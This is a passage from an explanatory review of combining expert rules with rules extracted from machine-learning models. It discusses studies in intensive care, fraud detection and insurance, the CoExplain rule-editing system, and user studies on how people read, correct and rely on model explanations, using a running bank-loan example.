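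Digitale and colleagues organised this kind of review for a model that predicts when a child in intensive care can come off a ventilator. They extracted 46 rules from the model and surveyed 25 clinicians. For each rule, the survey described the group of patients it covered and asked whether their chance of coming off the ventilator successfully was higher or lower than average. Clinicians took a median of 20 minutes to complete the survey. Asking for their judgment before revealing the model's answer is worth copying, because people can easily invent a reason for a rule they have already seen.

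The clinicians and the model mostly agreed, but they differed sharply on Rule 45. In the training data, no patient in this group came off the ventilator successfully within the time window, while the clinicians rated the group's chances as above average. In the two test sets, the success rates were 20% and 40%. The clinicians were right to doubt the figure of zero, but their reasoning may have been faulty too. The children in this group had been on a ventilator for only 12 hours, and Digitale and colleagues suspect that some clinicians misread this as a sign that the children were ready to come off it. Disagreement with an expert is a good reason to investigate a rule, but it doesn't show whether the rule or the expert is wrong.

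### Recording where a rule came from

Once a rule is in the rule base, its wording doesn't show whether it came from a regulation, an employee's experience or a model. *XAI-LAW* (2026) describes a system that combines hand-coded articles of a criminal code with rules learned from past judgments. When a learned rule contributes to a verdict, the system marks the verdict as relying on earlier judgments, so a user can give the learned rule less weight than the code itself.

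A fuller record also helps with later review. *A Multi-Analyst LLM Pipeline for Auditable Rule Discovery* (2026), which uses language models to propose rules for physiological signals, stores the prompt, the run date, the model version and a digital fingerprint of the output. It also records when the human reviewer made the decision and the type of reason given. For the loan rule, the employee could note the version of the tree, the correction imposed on it beforehand, the 556 repayments out of 600 loans, the reason for accepting the rule and the approver's name. If the bank later finds an error in the tree's training data, it can find and retest every rule that came from that tree.

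### When a model's own rules judge it

People can also use the record to prevent circular validation. If someone adopts rules from a model and then checks the model against the rule base, they are partly comparing the model with its own rules.

The loan example shows how much this can distort the result. The employee's original rule agrees with the uncorrected tree on six of the eight kinds of applicant it covers (75%). If the employee adds the three adopted rules without correcting the tree, agreement rises to 10 of 12 kinds (83%), although neither side has improved. With the corrected tree, agreement is 100%, because rectification forced agreement on eight kinds and copying produced it on the other four.

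Relative accuracy, the measure from the diabetes study, has the same weakness. In the 1,000-loan example, the model's score against the employee's original rule was 108/120, or 0.90. Adopting "if I > 30 and PP = 1, then grant" adds 556 correct answers, and the model matches all of them because the rule is faithful to it. The score rises to 664/676, or 0.98, even though the model has not changed.

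One remedy is to judge a model only against rules that originated with people. If next year's model conflicts with a rule adopted from an earlier model, the two models disagree. The employee has no reason to side with the older one and has to use outcomes to decide between them.

But outcomes can be circular too, because the bank sees them only for the loans it grants, and a new model trained on its records has the same gap. *Patching the Blind Spots* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in fraud detection at eBay. Filters block suspicious transactions before the company records them, so the training data contain only approved ones. To get an independent test, the company approves a small group of transactions regardless of their score.

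Further training made the fraud detector worse on this group. Even a carefully tuned update lowered recall, the share of fraud found, by 7.69 percentage points at the same precision. Qu and colleagues attribute this to bias in the training data. They also had language models study the detector's weak points and propose readable rules for the fraud it missed. Adding these rules to the unchanged detector raised recall by 2.26 points at the same precision. The rules did not come from the detector's own predictions, but the test would also suit rules that do, because neither the detector nor the rules chose the cases. A bank could run an equivalent test by approving a small random share of all applicants, not just of the disputed ones as suggested earlier.

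Labels that record people's decisions cause a related problem. Digitale and colleagues acknowledge that their model mainly predicts when clinicians choose to take a child off the ventilator, rather than whether an earlier attempt would have worked. Clinicians who agree with such a model may partly be recognising their own habits.

### Expert and data-driven rules in practice

There is little evidence that experts gain from adopting a model's rules. Most published cases test a combined system, and few measure the adopted rules' contribution separately.

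*Rulex Platform* (Muselli, Verda and colleagues, 2024) describes an Italian insurer that wanted to detect fraudulent car-accident claims. Its experts had collected rules over the years, but these depended heavily on who had written them and went out of date as fraudsters changed tactics. The insurer first automated the existing rules and later added new ones learned directly from past claims. The resulting system had four expert rules and 71 learned ones, with at most five conditions each.

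| Test claims | Flagged as fraud | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 384 | 56 | 440 |
| Honest | 8,836 | 32,182 | 41,018 |

The system caught 87.3% of the fraudulent claims but also flagged 21.5% of the honest ones. About one in 24 flagged claims was fraudulent, compared with one in 94 of all claims. That rate could help decide which claims to investigate, but it is far too low for rejecting claims automatically. The paper reports a Youden index (the share of fraudulent claims flagged plus the share of honest claims not flagged, minus one) of 0.69, but its counts give 0.66.

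Muselli and colleagues work for the company that sells the software. They do not report how the four expert rules performed alone, so readers cannot tell how much the 71 learned rules added. One of the learned rules shows why every learned rule needs a stated reason. It classifies a claim as fraud if the policy belongs to certain classes and started after 16 September 2012. As older policies expire, almost every policy in those classes will meet the date condition, and the rule will classify claims from more and more honest customers as fraud.

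*Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* (Trojan, Laurenzi and colleagues, 2024) compares an expert's rules with learned ones for predicting unplanned medical visits, using symptom diaries from 214 patients. The expert's seven conditions, such as weight gain with shortness of breath, caught none of the recorded events. The learned rules had a recall of 19% and a precision of 5%, about five times the 1% of diary entries that preceded or coincided with a visit. They were far from ready to adopt, but two oncologists used them as a starting point and suggested changes, such as tighter conditions or a blood test in place of a consultation. Trojan and colleagues think some of these changes could raise precision.

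The most thorough test comes from intensive care. In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) extracted 3,198 rules from a random forest and used a statistical method to reduce them to 389. Three clinicians scored each rule for plausibility, and the researchers removed those with both the lowest plausibility score and poor accuracy, which left 180. A panel of 15 clinicians then revised the rules' conditions by majority vote, without seeing any test results.

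On data from a hospital in another country, the revised rules reached an F1 score of 0.53, compared with 0.48 for the forest at its best threshold. They caught 1,045 of 2,529 emergencies, slightly fewer than the forest's 1,109, but raised fewer false alarms. They also gave less warning, with a median of 20 minutes instead of 40. This is good evidence that rules extracted from a model can still work elsewhere after experts revise them. However, Wang and colleagues did not report how the 389 unrevised rules performed at the second hospital, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the clinicians' revisions. The rules also average almost nine conditions each, which is too many for most people to apply without a computer.

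In the ventilator study, removing the three rules on which clinicians and the model disagreed most had a much smaller effect. At a second hospital, it raised the AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases, from 0.791 to 0.799. Digitale and colleagues consider this too small to matter clinically. They also tried removing different numbers of rules and had no separate data for choosing among them, so the best result may be slightly inflated.

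## How people perform when they write and correct rules

Methods for reconciling rules usually assume a person who states correct rules and applies them the same way every time. Most experiments described so far could not test this assumption, because software took the person's place or experts only reviewed rules that a program had extracted. User studies come closer to testing it. They measure how well people understand a model, how good the model is after people correct it, and how good the decisions are that people and the model make together. One of these can improve while another gets worse. Nearly all the participants were students or paid online volunteers, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to loan officers or doctors.

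### From a written rule to a neural network

CoExplain, the system presented in *Editable XAI*, lets a user write rules as a small decision tree and converts the tree into a neural network, which training can then improve. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. The conversion has three steps:

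1. Each test in the tree becomes two neurons, one for "true" and one for "false". The "true" neuron for I > 20 calculates I − 20 and outputs 1 if the result is positive and 0 if it is negative. The threshold is stored in the bias.
2. Each path becomes a neuron that outputs 1 only if all its tests hold. For two tests with outputs p and q, it calculates max(0, p + q − 1).
3. Each class becomes an output neuron, which adds up the paths leading to that class and caps the total at 1.

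Under the rule "if I > 20 and PP = 1, then grant", both tests output 1 for the applicant with an income of 25 and a permanent position, so the path's neuron outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the income were 15, the neuron would output 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. If the tests are sharp, the network and the tree agree on every case. CoExplain makes the tests smooth because training works through small adjustments, so an income just over 20 counts as only partly over it. The program also adds spare neurons with weights of zero, which have no effect at first but let the network learn new conditions later.

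The user can then ask for two kinds of improvement. A threshold update adjusts only the thresholds, and the user can lock any of them. A topology update can adjust everything, so conditions may appear, disappear or change places. During training, the program repeatedly fits a new decision tree to the network and minimises

L = L_data + λ₁ × L_behaviour + λ₂ × L_structure.

The first term measures the network's errors on the training data. The second measures how much the new tree's predictions differ from those of the user's tree. The third depends on how many insertions, deletions and changes would turn one tree into the other. Training relies on calculating how a small change in a weight would affect each term. A count of edits cannot be used to calculate this, so another model learns to estimate the count from the network's weights. The user sets λ₁ and λ₂ with two sliders.

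These are soft constraints, so a topology update can override a rule the user wrote, whereas rectification would enforce it. The displayed tree is also only a surrogate for the network. It matched the network on about 97% of cases in the user study, so the network could still occasionally break a displayed rule.

### Students who edited a model's rules

In the main study, 43 university students worked on predicting income, house prices and heart disease from four or five features. One group could only read the model's tree, another could edit it without help, and the third used CoExplain. To make the students and the model disagree, the researchers split each dataset into two populations, trained the model on one, and gave the students a guideline rule learned from the other. The students then predicted the model's answer for 20 cases per task, first with the tree hidden and then with it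 visible.

| Effect on | Measure | Read only | Edit alone | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Model's answer predicted, income, tree hidden / visible | 66.6% / 77.1% | 80.6% / 87.5% | 81.4% / 91.9% |
| Person | The same, house prices | 61.6% / 61.9% | 82.5% / 89.6% | 80.6% / 87.6% |
| Person | The same, heart disease | 60.5% / 74.4% | 89.2% / 92.8% | 84.4% / 93.9% |
| Model | Accuracy on the model's original population | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
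| Model | Accuracy on the guideline population | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Model | Edits separating its tree from the guideline rule | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Effort | Editing time | – | 7.2 min | 3.4 min |

Students who had edited the tree predicted the model's answers 14 to 29 percentage points better, with the tree hidden, than students who had only read it. The researchers attribute this to the generation effect, people's tendency to remember what they have produced themselves. A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that the editors were predicting a model that followed their own rules, while the readers were predicting one that contradicted the guideline they had just learned. A fourth group, reading a model that already matched the guideline, would have separated the two explanations.

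Whether an edited model outperforms the unedited one depends on the cases it is used on. Editing alone gained 22 points on the guideline population and lost 19 on the original one. CoExplain gained 26 and lost 9, so it would beat the unedited model if more than about a quarter of future cases came from the guideline population. For editing alone, that share would have to be nearly half. The gains on the guideline population varied widely between tasks, and the overall difference between the three groups on this measure was not statistically significant.

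A preliminary study with 14 students suggests why people who edited alone lost so much accuracy. Most of the students preferred rules that matched their own reasoning to a more accurate guideline rule, and they often struggled to choose thresholds. The bank employee may likewise be right that low earners are a greater risk but have no good reason for setting the threshold at 30. In that case, it makes sense to keep the employee's conditions and use data to choose the number, unless it is a legal limit.

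CoExplain cut editing time by 53%. A user of the heart disease model would have to label an estimated 148 cases, taking about 16 minutes, to achieve the same result by retraining. This estimate assumes that the labels always follow the guideline, so real people might take longer to achieve the same effect.

Participants accepted 89.74% of the edits that CoExplain proposed. They may have judged well, since the edits tended to raise accuracy, but the acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether they rejected bad edits. One pharmacy student accepted a threshold for maximum heart rate because the numbers were unfamiliar. Another participant considered following the software after it had repeatedly dropped the age of a house from the rules. People who accept a change because they don't know the answer can't check it, so the edited rule comes partly from the model.

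### Whether the order of errors biases corrections

In explanatory interactive learning, the program chooses which explanations to show the person and in what order. If early impressions influenced later corrections, the same person could give different feedback about the same model. Nourani and colleagues raised this concern in 2021 after finding that people who first saw a system succeed relied on it too much, while those who first saw it fail underestimated it. But their participants chose which cases to inspect and could not correct the system.

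*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) tested the concern on a correction task, in two experiments with 713 online participants. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box where a fictitious model had supposedly found a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. Feedback quality was the share of the correct area that the participant's final box covered, and agreement was the share of the model's box that the final box covered.

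The first experiment had 359 people and a single session of 40 images, and the model was right on 60% of them. For one group the model improved from 40% correct in the first half to 80% in the second, for another it got worse by the same amount, and for a third it stayed constant. Average feedback quality across the three groups was 0.76, 0.76 and 0.75. Order had its clearest effect on difficult images with a misplaced box. People who had seen most of the errors early agreed less with these wrong boxes, with an average agreement of 0.19, than people in the other groups, who averaged 0.24. Ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness were almost identical, between 3.06 and 3.13 on a seven-point scale.

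In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed the model had been updated in between. In the first session, the model was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. The second session was the same for everyone. Feedback quality in the second session was 0.78 in every group, and neither agreement nor trust differed significantly between groups. A bank could therefore probably keep the same reviewers after each update, provided it tells them the model has changed.

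Image difficulty affected feedback quality much more than the order of presentation did. In the first experiment, feedback quality was 0.88 on easy images and 0.62 on difficult ones. It was also lower when the model's box was wrong (0.69) than when it was right (0.80), so people were less exact when a correction was needed. Rectification would apply these inexact corrections literally. For hard cases, a second reviewer is likely to help more than a different order of presentation. However, moving a box takes only seconds, and first impressions might matter more when people have to think through a rule.

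Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan reported in 2020 that people who corrected a system trusted it less and underestimated its accuracy. Their extended study, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), gives weaker support for this. In its first experiment, 107 online workers judged a face detector that was always 80% accurate. Some only marked its answers as right or wrong, and others also redrew its boxes. The researchers found no significant difference in trust or estimated accuracy, though they describe the result as a loss of trust. The people who redrew boxes did have a more negative view of how the system had changed.

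In two further experiments, 144 online workers and 94 computer science students judged a system that classified passages from textbooks. Correcting the words behind its predictions had no significant effect on trust. People in every group came to believe that the system was becoming more accurate, although its accuracy never changed. A corrected model therefore still needs to be tested, even if an employee thinks the correction has worked.

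### Reading a rule and remembering it

An employee has to keep two rules in mind at once to notice a conflict between them. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested how well people can use even one set of rules. They compared decision trees with weights, an explanation that multiplies each feature by a number and adds up the results. The 340 online participants predicted how an AI would classify wines or mushrooms described by six features. They saw a tree, a list of weights or a mixture of both, and on some trials they had to work from memory.

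When participants could see the rules, shown as a tree, they predicted the AI's answer correctly on 78.7% of mushroom trials and 74.8% of wine trials. From memory, they were correct on 63.9% of trials in both tasks, where guessing would give 50%. Participants given weights did about as well from memory as with the explanation in view. Neither format was consistently better. With the explanation visible, participants did better on mushrooms with rules than with weights (78.7% against 65.6%), but from memory they did better on wine with weights than with rules (72.3% against 63.9%).

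The trees matched the AI on 90% of the cases, so anyone who followed a visible tree perfectly would have scored about 90%. Participants scored 11 to 15 points lower than that, even though they had passed a comprehension test that another 300 people failed. This casts doubt on the assumption that people apply rules consistently, even for trees with two or three levels.

In preliminary sessions with 24 students, some remembered the wrong threshold. One compared a value with 0.56 when the tree's threshold was 0.72. A mistake like this can hide a conflict. If the bank employee remembered the 20 in the credit tree's rule "if I > 20 and PP = 1, then grant" as 30, they would see nothing to correct.

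Participants also had to change one feature so that the AI's answer would switch. On wine, they succeeded in 26.8% of trials with rules and 43.6% with weights. The researchers' simulation of this task suggests that people with rules often just repeated an earlier change. Looking for a conflict between two rules also requires imagining cases other than the one on the screen. Bin Rawshan and colleagues did not ask anyone to do this, but their results are a good reason to let software find the conflicts and then show the employee both rules side by side.

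### Explanations that are partly wrong

Displaying the rules together helps only if the extracted rule describes the model correctly. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 2026) measured what happens when an explanation is partly wrong, although they tested highlighted parts of a curve instead of rules. Their 200 online participants, all with university degrees, learned to predict how a simulated AI sorted curves into two classes based on whether one short section contained a peak or a valley. The highlighting covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of that section, and any remaining highlighting fell on an irrelevant part of the curve. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants made 20 predictions without feedback.

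| Correctness of the highlighting | Participants | AI's answer predicted | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

At 70% correctness, participants did little better than guessing, and a further drop to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% is inconclusive because the data are compatible with both a loss of 15 percentage points and a gain of two, so we can't conclude that an explanation that is 85% correct is good enough. These percentages aren't comparable to a rule's precision, because a misplaced highlight misleads people differently from a rule with a few exceptions.

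Participants had little sense of how poorly they understood the AI. In the two groups given the worst explanations, 40% and 37% agreed that they understood how it worked, compared with 59% of participants given correct explanations. An employee who sees an unfaithful rule may therefore feel well informed and object to something the model does not do.

In the same study, 23 participants who saw fully correct highlighting predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers, but only 12 of them could name the right pattern. Nine named a wrong one and two found none. An unfamiliar curve is hard to put into words, and experts may describe their own field better. But if experts have the same difficulty, a rule they give in an interview can be less accurate than their own decisions, which is another reason to test it on cases with known answers.

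### Agreement and the joint decision

People may understand a model better, and the model may follow them more closely, without their joint decisions improving. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) is one of the few studies to include experts as well as lay people. Participants could correct a model's concepts, the human-readable features from which it derived its prediction. The corrections brought the person and the model into closer agreement but did not significantly raise their joint accuracy. Among lay people, the corrections helped only those who worked with an inaccurate model, and the researchers saw signs of excessive trust.

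Explanations also do little to stop people from accepting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people successfully overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Decisions improved because people followed correct advice more often, and there was no sign that they had become better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

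Inexperienced users may be especially easy to persuade. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people with no AI experience read an AI's explanation in words and could then switch to its suggestion. They switched in 76.7% of cases where they had been wrong and the AI was right, and in 73.3% of cases where the AI was wrong.

None of these explanations came with a written rule that people could check the advice against. Warning people when a prediction contradicts such a rule might reduce over-acceptance, but a study would have to compare decisions with and without the warning to show this.

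### What people retain without the model

If people learn from a model's explanations, they should make better decisions when they later work without the model. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), participants classified images alone, then with an AI that explained its answers, and then alone again. In all six groups, accuracy was about the same at the end as at the start.

Assistance can even leave people worse at working alone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved 12 fraction problems with or without an AI and then three more on their own. Those who had used the AI solved fewer of the last three and gave up more often. Part of the gap may come from how participants were selected, because the researchers removed people who could not solve the basic problems, but someone in the AI group could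 pass that check by submitting the AI's answers.

In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), a study with 160 participants, some people received correct advice with an incorrect explanation. They picked up flawed reasoning from the explanation and performed worse once they no longer had the AI's help. At a bank, an unfaithful or false rule can therefore harm an employee's judgment even when the prediction it accompanies is right.

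People who use AI help may protect their learning by actively working through the task. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that, among 97 people who played a game with AI help, those who did better with help tended to do worse without it. But people who put their reasoning into words on at least 40% of their turns later outperformed a group that had never had help. They chose to do this, so greater motivation may explain the difference. The result still fits the idea behind CoExplain, that people learn more from writing rules than from reading them.

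The CoExplain study tested students in a single session of about an hour, so it cannot show whether they remembered the rules later. Longer studies of other kinds of assistance are not encouraging. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged news more accurately while talking to an AI, but their unassisted accuracy on new items declined over four weeks. The study had no comparison group, as *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) points out, so the AI may not have caused the decline.

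A written rule base makes memory less important, because the bank keeps an adopted rule even if the employee forgets it. The employee still has to apply the rule correctly and recognise cases it does not fit. *Verification Learning Theory* distinguishes between applying a rule when told that it applies and judging new cases unaided months later. A bank could test both by giving employees new applications several months after they last used the model, some with the rule base at hand and some without.
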